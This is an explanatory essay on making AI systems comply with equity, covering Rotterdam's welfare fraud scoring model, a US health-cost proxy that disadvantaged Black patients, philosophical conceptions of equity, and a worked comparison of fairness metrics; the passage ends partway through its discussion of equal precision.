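# Making AI systems comply with values such as equity, and what makes their use socially acceptable

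## Background: equity, acceptance and social bonds

Whether an AI system can comply with a value such as equity is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one. Engineers need a standard precise enough to build to and test against, but a society that has to live with the system needs to know more than whether it passed the test. The question arises for scoring systems, which give each person a number used to make one kind of decision, and for language models, which are general-purpose text generators that people use for many tasks their makers never listed.

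The Dutch city of Rotterdam's use of machine learning to select welfare recipients for investigation is unusually well documented. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained and analysed the model, its source code and, through a mistake by the city, its training data. About 30,000 Rotterdam residents live on welfare benefits, and every year the city investigates some of them for breaking the rules. From 2017 to 2021 it chose many of these people using the model, built with the consultancy Accenture, which gave every recipient a fraud risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked recipients by score and picked from the top of the list, on average about 1,000 people a year. Some only had to show bank statements, while others received home visits from investigators who reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment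 demands or the loss of the benefit.

The score was higher for parents, women, young people and people short of money. The journalists also made two copies of the city's records that gave everyone either poor Dutch or good Dutch. The model flagged people about 2.2 times as often in the copy in which everyone had poor Dutch.

Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* points out that the people on the list did not know how the city calculated the number. They therefore could not say whether they would accept it.

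One recipient described a terrible atmosphere at meetings with the municipality and said she needed two years to recover. She spoke to reporters under the name Imane because she feared repercussions from city officials. Her account, on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site, covers the whole experience of being investigated, not only the score that started it.

Governments are still introducing systems of this kind. In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions was testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier a member of parliament had asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for groups protected by equality law. The department does not use AI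 to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, according to the reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), which gave no figures on those groups. That reply is compatible with the test, since a review checks whether a claim is correct and need not allege fraud.

### How the two kinds of system work

To train a scoring system, developers gather records of people whose outcomes they already know and label each one. Rotterdam used 12,707 earlier investigations, labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". An algorithm then searches for combinations of inputs that separate the two labels. The Rotterdam model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. A 2023 pilot in Amsterdam, described in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, scored new applications from only 15 data points. Rotterdam's method,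 a gradient boosting machine, combines 500 small decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person's data, such as whether the person is a woman, and then assigns a value. Each new tree corrects for errors the earlier ones made. The score is the sum of all the values, rescaled.

The score has no effect until somebody sets a threshold, the level above which the system flags a person. In Rotterdam's own evaluation code, the threshold was the cutoff for the highest tenth of scores. Setting the threshold is a policy choice that no algorithm can settle. A lower threshold catches more real breaches but also sends investigators to more people who have done nothing wrong.

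Many of the problems in a scoring system come from its labels. Rotterdam's "yes fraud" label covered unintended breaches as well as deliberate ones, so a resident who misread a form got the same label as one who cheated. The labelled cases were also a poor sample of the city. Some came from random checks, but others came from anonymous tips or themed investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data carried the fraud label, whereas random checks found breaches among only about 21 per cent of recipients. People under 27 made up nearly 7 per cent of recipients but only 0.4 per cent of the training data, or 52 people. Age was nonetheless the most influential input, so the high scores of the youngest recipients were based on very little data.

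In the city's evaluation, the model was 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined the performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing" and thought it was clearly too weak to use responsibly.

Public agencies score people to find those who need support, as well as to identify suspects. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) evaluates support systems by the share of the truly worst-off that they identify. Because a flag in these systems brings help, they harm the people they overlook, whereas a system that looks for suspects harms the people it wrongly flags.

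Developers begin building a language model with pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict how it continues. When the model predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) reports that the text used for its model Claude Opus 5 contained more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After pre-training, a model can continue a text but is not yet a usable assistant.

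Developers shape a model's behaviour in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples of the work they want from it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer and penalises the kind they do not. Some developers add written principles. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, sets out at length how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and why. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Anthropic uses the document in training partly by having Claude produce practice conversations, suitable answers and rankings of possible answers based on it. Later models then train on that material.

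A scoring system gives each person one number and applies one threshold, so an auditor can check equity by counting who ends up above it. A language model might explain to a claimant what she is entitled to, summarise her file for an official, or draft the letter refusing her claim. None of these tasks produces a score to compare across groups, and any unfairness may lie in the tone of the text or in what it omits.

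### Equity and formal equality

Equity means treating people according to relevant differences in need, starting point or burden, which may require unequal treatment. It differs from formal equality, which means treating people identically whatever group they belong to. Under formal equality, a school gives every pupil the same printed exam paper and two hours to finish it. Under equity, it gives a pupil with poor sight a large-print copy and an extra half hour. The extra time is fair because it lets the exam measure her knowledge of the subject, as it is meant to. Giving extra time to pupils whose parents know the headteacher would also be unequal treatment, but it would not be equitable. Disagreements about equity in real cases are therefore about which differences are relevant.

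Rotterdam's model failed even the simpler standard of formal equality. In the journalists' experiments, a woman was about 1.25 times as likely to be above the threshold as a man with otherwise identical records. Removing gender and language from the inputs would have fixed this and brought the system closer to formal equality, but it is much less clear that it would have made the system equitable. Benefit recipients must report changes in their finances and living situation, and someone still learning Dutch will presumably make more honest mistakes in doing so. The training label counts those mistakes as fraud. A model without a language field can still learn this pattern from other inputs, and in Rotterdam several fields about contact with the municipality also recorded whether a person had met the city's Dutch requirement.

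An equitable city might respond to the same difference in language by sending a translated letter or phoning before it opens an investigation. This would also treat people differently by language, but it would reduce their burden, whereas the score increased it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin, and Rotterdam came to regard its language inputs as an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

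A serious objection is that a model built to find breaches will score some groups higher if those groups actually breach the rules more often. The journalists could not check whether they did, because the city withheld the labels. Lighthouse Reports concedes the point, but adds that recorded fraud may be higher in a group because investigators looked there more. The several formulas for comparing groups under these conditions do not all give the same result.

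Industry practice leans towards formal equality. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) reviewed 65 non-academic documents, such as company guidelines and technical articles, and found that they commonly explain fairness as non-discrimination and equal treatment across groups. A developer who follows that guidance strictly could design the exam so that everyone gets the same paper and two hours to complete it.

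### Acceptance, acceptability and the ties between people

Social acceptance means that people use, tolerate or support a technology. Ethical acceptability depends on whether moral reasons can justify the technology's use, whatever people now think of it. Social acceptability is a community's considered and revisable judgement that a use is tolerable or welcome on its actual terms. Philosophers disagree about how the three relate, but the Rotterdam case shows why they need separate terms. A recipient who does not know how her score is calculated may put up with it for years. She accepts the system in a sense, but she has not judged its terms, because nobody has told her what they are. Lighthouse Reports approached dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam disclosed enough for outsiders to make such a judgement.

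Social bonds are ties of affection, trust and cooperation. Some are close ties between family members, partners or friends. Others connect strangers, such as a claimant and an official she has never met, or whole groups, such as long-settled residents and newcomers. In *AI for Humanity*, a summary of work by a research group at the University of Michigan, Melville (2026) notes that people learn to trust those they know through reputation, gossip and shared stories, whereas trust in strangers came to depend on institutions such as professional credentials and the power to strike off bad practitioners.

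A fraud score most obviously affects trust between strangers. Imane's fear of the municipality is one example of damaged trust, and a model that learns partly from anonymous tips also uses residents' suspicions of one another. A fraud score can also affect relationships at home. Rotterdam's inputs included housemates and the length of a person's current or last relationship, and people with housemates scored higher. A recipient who knew this would have had a reason to live alone, though most could not have known, and whether anyone acted on it is unknown. Language models raise a different worry about close ties. One of the essays that Melville summarises warns that if an assistant were so capable that it acted as its user's proxy, the user might fail to develop relations with other people. The essay offers this as speculation, without measurements.

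### What it means for a system to comply

The most modest claim of compliance is that a system's behaviour meets a stated standard in the cases tested. For fairness, that standard is a requirement, which Nguyen and colleagues define as an explicit and verifiable statement of what the system should do in its context. Anthropic (2026) gives an example from a related value, political even-handedness. The company sent its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 a set of 1,350 paired requests on 150 topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political sides, and had another Claude model grade whether the two answers matched in depth and quality. Without added instructions, the model scored 97.9 per cent, against 86.2 for its predecessor. However, it scored lower than its predecessor on a companion measure of how often it acknowledged other points of view, at 41.4 per cent against 45.7, so improvement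 on one measure does not guarantee improvement on a related one.

A more ambitious claim is that the behaviour will still meet the standard in situations nobody tested. The evidence on language models is discouraging. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed nine leading models in three invented jobs, including a support agent told to look for sales while dealing with a confused elderly customer. They reworded each scenario five ways while keeping every morally relevant fact the same, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of seriousness. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently across all three jobs, and success in one did not predict success in another. The scenarios were dilemmas with two defensible answers, where rewording presumably sways a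 model most easily, and models may well be more consistent on everyday requests. However, hard cases about equity tend to be dilemmas of this sort.

How developers state the standard affects both claims. Askell and colleagues grant that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, which suits testing. But they prefer to cultivate judgement because they think a narrow rule can generalise badly. A model that learns to always recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, might come to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. They present this as their current understanding and acknowledge that their models may fall short of the document.

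The most demanding claim is that the system itself holds the value, and produces equitable answers because it understands what makes them equitable. A 2026 paper in *Nature* by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities argues that existing tests cannot establish this. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) addresses that paper's central difficulty, which is that good moral outputs do not guarantee that anything like moral reasoning produced them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives some grounds for doubt, as it found that several of 13 models gave lofty justifications that their choices did not live up to. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that such empirical criticism has gone too far, because leading models asked to write marking criteria for moral analyses covered 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in criteria written by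 people. But it leaves open how such performance relates to genuine competence, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even the use of the word "competence" for these systems is disputed.

Tests of behaviour can at least partly settle the two lesser claims. An auditor can state the standard, try the system on known cases, then try it on new ones. Whether a system holds a value is a separate, philosophical question. It has some practical interest because the *Nature* authors believe, as the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) reports, that proof of moral competence would probably be the best evidence of reliable behaviour at scale. But a system can be held to a standard without answering that question. Rotterdam's model, made up of 500 decision trees, held no view about fairness, but the city still tested its scores for bias, changed the inputs four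 times, and gave the model up when the bias remained.

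## Turning equity into a requirement that can be checked

If equity means treating people according to relevant differences, a developer has to know which differences are relevant before building anything. Philosophers have given several answers, which lead to different decisions even in a small case.

Suppose a hospital network runs a care programme that gives patients with complex illnesses a dedicated nurse and longer appointments. One place is left, and three patients could fill it. Ana and Ben both have diabetes and heart failure, are equally ill, and would each gain about six months of good health from the programme. Ana is poor, works two jobs and rarely sees a doctor. Ben has good insurance and sees a specialist every month. Carol is well off but much sicker than either, and would gain about one month of good health.

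### Five accounts of what equity demands

Under equality of opportunity, people with equal claims should have equal chances, whatever their family background or race. If claims are based on medical need, Ana and Ben must have the same chance of the place, and Ana's missed appointments must not count against her. How their claims compare with Carol's depends on whether "need" means being ill or being able to benefit, which the principle does not specify.

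John Rawls, an American political philosopher, held that social and economic inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He identified the least advantaged mainly by income, wealth and similar social goods, so his principle favours Ana. However, he was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and applying the principle to one hospital place goes beyond that use. To argue for it, he asked readers to imagine choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies the same device to AI and suggests that people behind the veil might oppose large gaps between those who gain from the technology and those who lose from it.

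Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, described a more flexible view, in which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Carol is the worst off in health, so her one good month gets extra weight. Somebody has to choose how much, and she gets the place only if a month for her counts more than six times as much as a month for Ana or Ben.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, compares people by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be. A place in the programme is worth less to Ana than to Ben if all the appointments fall during her working hours. An equitable programme might therefore offer her evening visits, which Ben does not need. Sen also warned that people who have lived with deprivation may come to accept it, so the network should not judge Ana's needs only by what she asks for.

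The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson holds that the aim of equality is a society whose members relate to one another as equals, so that nobody has to submit to others or put up with their contempt. On this view, the network should be judged by how it treats Ana while it decides. If she had to plead poverty in front of staff, the process would be objectionable even if she got the place. The network would serve her better by applying the same medical criteria to everyone and giving reasons to those it turns down.

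These accounts can be combined. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI systems subject to egalitarian norms of justice must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off.

### From a value to a number

Engineers cannot build a system directly from any of these accounts. Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing value-sensitive design in the 1980s as a method for bringing moral values into the design of computer systems from the start. Its practitioners study both direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who do not use it but are affected by it. In the care programme, the nurses who use the score are direct stakeholders, and most patients are indirect stakeholders because they never see it.

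*Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) places this method in a wider family of methods and distinguishes what is valuable from what people consider important. For example, some people think it important to treat other races differently, but that does not make discrimination valuable. Designers should therefore look for what people have reason to value, and critically examine what stakeholders tell them.

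His main tool is the values hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms that express what a value means in a given setting in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes his example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirement is at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, with a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area. A designer can also work up the hierarchy by asking what each requirement is for.

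The 450 square centimetres in the example is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and someone at the lecture asked whether a designer who cared about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question was important, but his method does not cover it. The hospital network faces a similar question, since it could spend money on more places instead of a better way to ration them.

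The first step in taking the care programme down the hierarchy is to choose a conception of equity, meaning a definition of what it requires here. Suppose the network chooses equality of opportunity, with medical need as the basis of a claim. Data can show that Ana is poorer and Carol is sicker, but not whether poverty or sickness gives the stronger claim. Gabriel argues more generally that nobody can work out what ought to be done just by studying what is the case, including what people already do or believe, because people can be mistaken.

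The next step is to set a norm, such as "patients with equally high medical need should have the same chance of a place, whatever their race". Van de Poel says a norm should be both an appropriate and a sufficient response to the value. This one is clearly appropriate, but Sen would doubt that it is sufficient, because Ana could get a place she has no time to use. The network could add a norm about evening visits, but it would have to judge whether equity requires one.

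The last step is to choose a measure and a limit. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, does this for a hospital triage system. He divides fairness into equal access, balanced error rates and the minimising of harm, attaches measures to each, and then turns one of them into a constraint:

|FNR₁ − FNR₂| ≤ ε

FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. The subscripts stand for two groups, and ε is the largest difference between their rates that the operator will tolerate. Other formulas are possible, but this one suits a care programme because such a programme harms the people it overlooks.

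Suppose that the network has 1,200 places and 2,000 patients with high need, of whom 400 are Black and 1,600 are white. Even a perfect system would miss 40 per cent of them. The requirement might read:

> Among registered adult patients with four or more active chronic conditions, the share who receive no offer of a place must not differ by more than 5 percentage points between Black and white patients. The score may use diagnoses and age but not past spending. An outside auditor checks this every January. The network reviews the requirement itself by 31 January 2028.

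An auditor can check this requirement, but every phrase in it involves a moral judgement. "Four or more active chronic conditions" counts mild asthma the same as heart failure. "Registered" leaves out people who have never managed to register with a doctor, who may be the worst off. Comparing Black and white patients does not show any gap between rich and poor.

The 5-point limit is a judgement too. Among 400 Black patients, 5 points is 20 people. A stricter limit would protect more of them but raise more false alarms. Even if the network chose at random among its 2,000 high-need patients, the gap would exceed 5 points in about one year out of 15. Setting the limit therefore means judging whether a false alarm is worse than overlooking 20 patients, which statistics cannot settle.

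The review date is there because values and circumstances change. Van de Poel lists several ways this happens. For instance, a technology's unexpected effects may make a value relevant that nobody thought was relevant before, or people may come to understand an old value differently.

Values can also conflict. An auditor cannot compare Black and white patients unless somebody records their race, which patients may reasonably want kept private. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) points out the same conflict in European law, which requires audits of high-risk AI systems for bias but restricts the collection of sensitive personal data. Van de Poel describes four ways of handling such conflicts. Designers can put the values on a common scale, set a minimum for each, specify one of them differently, or invent a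 design that avoids the conflict. In this case, the outside auditor might hold the race data so that the network never receives them.

### Choosing what the system predicts

The network still has to decide what its score should estimate. No database records need directly, so developers train the system to estimate something that the records do contain. This choice can defeat the purpose of a programme even when the predictions are accurate.

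The best-known case comes from the United States, where health systems used a commercial tool to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme much like the one above. The tool predicted future medical spending and used it as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) compared its scores with patients' actual health and found that Black patients were less likely to enter the programme than equally sick white patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients had better access to care and sought treatment more often, so their medical spending was higher for the same level of illness.

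Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. They later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes their warning that the findings came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre and might not apply elsewhere. However, the mechanism could operate wherever two groups differ in access to care.

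*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that the tool predicted spending equally well for Black and white patients, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. The study tested a method for finding such faults before anyone builds a full system. The researchers used 1,024 patient records, half from Black patients and half from white patients, to compare three possible prediction targets: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. They report that a sample of this size is enough to identify the least biased target. However, the method can only compare targets that somebody has proposed, and none of these three measures need directly.

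A cost-based score would put Ben ahead of Ana, although they are equally ill. That ranking would suit a network that aimed to save money, since it could save most on expensive patients. Choosing whether to predict cost or illness therefore means deciding what the programme is for. Rotterdam made a similar choice when it labelled honest mistakes as fraud.

### Instructions, preferences, interests and values

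A language model has no single outcome to predict, so its developers need a more general idea of what it should follow. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes six things it could follow: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. The differences are clearer in an example where a language model helps the manager of the care programme draw up the list.

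A model that followed instructions literally would answer "find our most expensive patients" with a list that had Ben near the top. A model that followed intentions would work out that the manager wanted to find patients who need help. That solves the problem of a badly expressed intention, but the intention itself can be bad. For example, a manager might want to keep difficult patients off the list.

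The model could instead serve the patients' preferences, as their behaviour reveals them. Ana's missed appointments would then look like a lack of interest. Gabriel objects that behaviour fits many sets of preferences, that people sometimes choose what harms them, and that some want to interfere with or hurt others. He also cites Sen's point that people adapt their preferences to deprivation. The model could try to work out what Ana would want if she were rational and fully informed. That would correct some mistakes but would not rule out harmful aims, because a well-informed person can still be malicious.

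If the model served people's interests, it would aim to improve Ana's health, whatever she asked for. But Ben and Carol have interests too, and there is only one place. Gabriel therefore prefers alignment with values, where the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. Such principles can combine the other goals. For example, the model might follow the manager's instructions as long as it protects patients' rights and shares places fairly. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, observes that alignment work still tends to treat preferences as if they were values, an assumption that philosophers increasingly question.

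This leaves the problem of whose values to use. Gabriel argues that finding the true moral theory would not solve it, because people hold different reasonable moral views, and even someone who had found the truth could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. He concludes that we need a fair way of choosing principles, and considers three. A society could look for principles that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. It could ask what principles people would choose behind the veil of ignorance. Or it could combine individual views through voting and discussion.

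Each has difficulties, including the search for shared principles. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including "justice and fairness", but disagreed about what the principles meant. Some people apply fairness only to the process, while others also care about who ends up better off. In terms of van de Poel's hierarchy, the documents agreed on the value but not on the requirement.

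Van de Poel suggests that stakeholders may also agree on design requirements while disagreeing about the values behind them. Someone who believes in equality of opportunity and someone who gives priority to the worse off could both accept the 5-point limit. Stakeholders may therefore find it easier to negotiate over a draft requirement than over the meaning of equity. However, Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect those of marginal ones.

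Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that current training methods do not provide a fair procedure of this kind. Their 2025 article, discussed in MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examines crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives a model's controversial answers sufficient justification or political legitimacy. In a 2025 paper listed on PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling* page, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling similarly conclude that "helpful, honest and harmless", a common formula for how AI should behave, is too incomplete to guide systems across many settings.

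### Whether a measure can stand for a value

A sceptic may object that equity is no longer equity once it is expressed as a 5-point gap in offers. Social scientists have long faced a version of this problem, because they study things such as intelligence or teaching quality that nobody can observe directly. They call such a thing a construct, and they ask whether a measure of it is valid, meaning that it captures the construct, and reliable, meaning that it gives stable results.

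Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to the study of fairness in computer systems. They divide validity into seven components, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises. The following questions apply these components to the network's measure of need, a count of active chronic conditions.

| Component | Question about the count of conditions |
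|---|---|
| Face validity | Is a count of illnesses a plausible measure of need? |
| Content validity | Does it cover all that need involves, such as pain or living alone? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures, such as a nurse's assessment? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else, such as how often a patient sees a doctor? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes, such as emergency admissions? |
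| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit established findings about need, such as that it rises with age? |
| Consequential validity | What changes once places depend on it? Might doctors record more diagnoses? |

The most troubling question here is about discriminant validity. Medical spending failed as a measure of need because it also reflected access to care. A count of conditions may have a milder form of the same fault, because the records include only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Ana rarely sees a doctor, so the count could understate her need too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to the use of one language model to grade another, which raises similar questions.

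Measuring a value is also harder than measuring a physical quantity. Engineers can check a thermometer against well-tested theories about heat, but equity has no comparable theories, so deciding whether a measure of equity is good requires a further value judgement. That judgement need not be arbitrary, because technical standards can record a reasoned consensus, as refrigeration engineers have done for safety.

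Selbst and colleagues (2019) raise a different objection, about abstraction. Computer scientists usually describe a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out the people and institutions around it. Selbst and colleagues want them to include those people and institutions, and warn against a "formalism trap", mistaking a mathematical definition for the whole meaning of fairness. The network's requirement is open to this criticism because it counts offers. If nurses phone Ana with the offer during working hours and she cannot answer, the network passes its audit even though she gets no care.

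The boundary matters even between two pieces of software. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank in which one component uses nationality to assess the risk of money laundering, as the law allows, and passes its risk score to a second component that sets credit limits. The second component never receives anyone's nationality, but it may still discriminate by nationality through the score.

The reply to both objections is that organisations cannot be held to a value that nobody measures. Basir complains that organisations rarely express their principles as binding constraints with metrics and thresholds, so the principles remain aspirations that are hard to audit. Writing down a number, as in "four or more conditions", also lets patients see and dispute the judgement behind it, which "we are committed to equity" does not. The objections do show that meeting the requirement is only evidence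 of equity, and that an auditor should sometimes look for people like Ana whom the measure misses, but they do not show that the network would do better without a requirement.

### How practitioners write fairness requirements

Evidence from the software industry supports this reply. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners whose work spanned 23 countries. Most of the fairness practices they described involved data, such as cleaning it or balancing the groups in it. Teams applied these practices inconsistently and documented fairness requirements incompletely. They often gave fairness lower priority than model performance, deadlines and missing features.

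The deadlines and features that compete with fairness are easy to check, because anyone can see whether a date has passed or a feature is missing. Interviews show that good intentions often fail to protect fairness from these competing priorities, but they cannot establish that a precise requirement would have protected it.

Ramadan and colleagues give an example of a vague requirement, that a loan system must ensure "applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". A developer cannot tell whether "fairly" refers to approval rates, errors or something else. "Financial background" might include income, which a lender has good reason to consider, or place of residence, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. In their view, a good requirement specifies at least four things: whom it protects, which characteristics should not normally affect the decision, which data the system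 may justifiably use even if groups differ on them, and which notion of fairness applies. Their position paper outlines software, not yet built, that would help engineers supply these details from a structured store of legal and technical knowledge.

Not every requirement needs a statistic, which matters for systems that act or write instead of producing scores. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) turn values into rules of the form "when this happens, do that, unless" in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*. In their case study, body sensors monitor a patient's health. They translate autonomy into consent, and consent into a rule that the system may track only the vital signs the patient has authorised.

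A program then searches the rules for contradictions. It found one in the case of a patient who withdraws part of her consent while the sensors are tracking her outdoors. One rule requires the tracking to stop and another requires it to continue, so the system would break a rule either way. People have to decide which rule should take priority. Developers could write similar rules for the language model in the care programme. One might require the model to include any recorded reason for missed appointments when it summarises a file.

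Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, come closest to answering the objection about abstraction, because they write requirements for a whole process, including its human steps. They adapted a method that safety engineers use to anticipate accidents. Analysts map every step and actor, look for points where unfairness could enter, rate how serious and how likely each one is, and specify a change to the process. They tried this on recruitment at a machinery company and a public university. Up to 27 per cent of the elements in a process carried a fairness hazard, and the remedies included independent review and collective decisions. Staff found the hazards relevant and most of the remedies appropriate, but said that conditions in their organisations might prevent some remedies from being adopted. Their approval is weaker evidence than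 a measured change in who gets hired. Still, analysts using this method would have a good chance of noticing the problem of the phone call that Ana could not answer.

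## Choosing a fairness measure and knowing what it rules out

The hospital network compared false negative rates. A benefits office that uses scores to choose whom to investigate has reason to compare how often it wrongly flags people in each group, because those people bear most of the harm. It can choose among several fairness measures, each supported by a serious moral argument, but it usually cannot satisfy them all when groups have different base rates.

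Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims from newcomers who are still learning the language and 1,000 from long-settled residents. Errors appear in 500 of the newcomers' claims and 300 of the settled residents', so the base rates are 50 and 30 per cent. A scoring system flags some claims for investigation. In each group, it catches 80 per cent of the claims with errors, and 80 per cent of its flags are correct. These figures are enough to fill in a table of right and wrong flags, which computer scientists call a confusion matrix.

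| | Newcomers | Settled residents |
|---|---|---|
| Error, flagged (true positive, TP) | 400 | 240 |
| Error, not flagged (false negative, FN) | 100 | 60 |
| No error, flagged (false positive, FP) | 100 | 60 |
| No error, not flagged (true negative, TN) | 400 | 640 |

Most measures for comparing groups are fractions of these counts. In the formulas below, N is the size of the group.

| Measure | Formula | Newcomers | Settled residents |
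|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / N | 50% | 30% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 8.6% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive share | FP / N | 10% | 6% |

The groups have equal precision and equal false negative rates, but a newcomer who fills in every box correctly has a 20 per cent chance of an investigation, against 8.6 per cent for a settled resident who does the same. These percentages are the false positive rates, which are easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. That share is 20 per cent in both groups.

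All these measures except the flag rate rely on the recorded outcome being correct. If officials record errors more readily in newcomers' claims, as may have happened with some groups in Rotterdam, the measures will reproduce that bias. They also need a definite outcome, which is one reason they are poorly suited to language models.

### What each measure protects

Demographic parity requires equal flag rates:

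P(flag | newcomer) = P(flag | settled resident)

People who favour statistical parity care about how a benefit or burden is spread across groups, regardless of the recorded outcomes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify when predicting crime. It also helps where nobody trusts the labels, because it does not use them. However, even a perfect system would violate it here, because it would flag 500 newcomers and 300 settled residents. If the office insisted on 400 flags in each group, it would investigate at least 100 settled residents with correct claims and miss at least 100 newcomers' errors, however good its predictions were.

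The four-fifths rule is a looser version from US guidelines on hiring, issued in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), enforcement agencies generally took it as evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group:

lower selection rate / highest selection rate < 0.8

To apply the rule, the office must decide what counts as being selected. If flags brought help, the selection rates would be 30 per cent for settled residents and 50 per cent for newcomers, a ratio of 0.6, which is below the limit. Since flags here bring investigations, it makes more sense to compare the rates at which people avoid investigation. These are 50 per cent for newcomers and 70 per cent for settled residents, a ratio of 0.71, which is still below the limit.

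The two calculations can disagree when flags are rarer. If the office flagged 5 per cent of newcomers and 3 per cent of settled residents, the ratio of flag rates would still be 0.6, but the ratio of escape rates would be 0.98. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers ratios to differences because a small absolute gap can hide disproportionate harm when rates are low. A ratio can also hide that harm if the office compares escape rates instead of flag rates.

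The rule is losing its official standing. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law on job discrimination, voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the selection standards that contain it, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act for practices with a disparate impact on a group, but they have lost a numerical guide to that liability.

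Equal false positive rates require

P(flag | no error, newcomer) = P(flag | no error, settled resident)

Equal false positive rates reflect the moral concern that people who have done nothing wrong should run the same risk of a burden, whatever their group. They suit investigations, detention and other decisions where being flagged harms people. Equal false negative rates mean that people who do have the outcome are equally likely to be missed, whatever their group, and suit programmes where being flagged brings help. Chouldechova calls the two together error rate balance, and other authors call them equalised odds. An office normally learns the truth only about claims it investigates, so to estimate either rate it also has to check a random sample of the claims it did not flag.

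Equal precision requires

P(error | flag, newcomer) = P(error | flag, settled resident)

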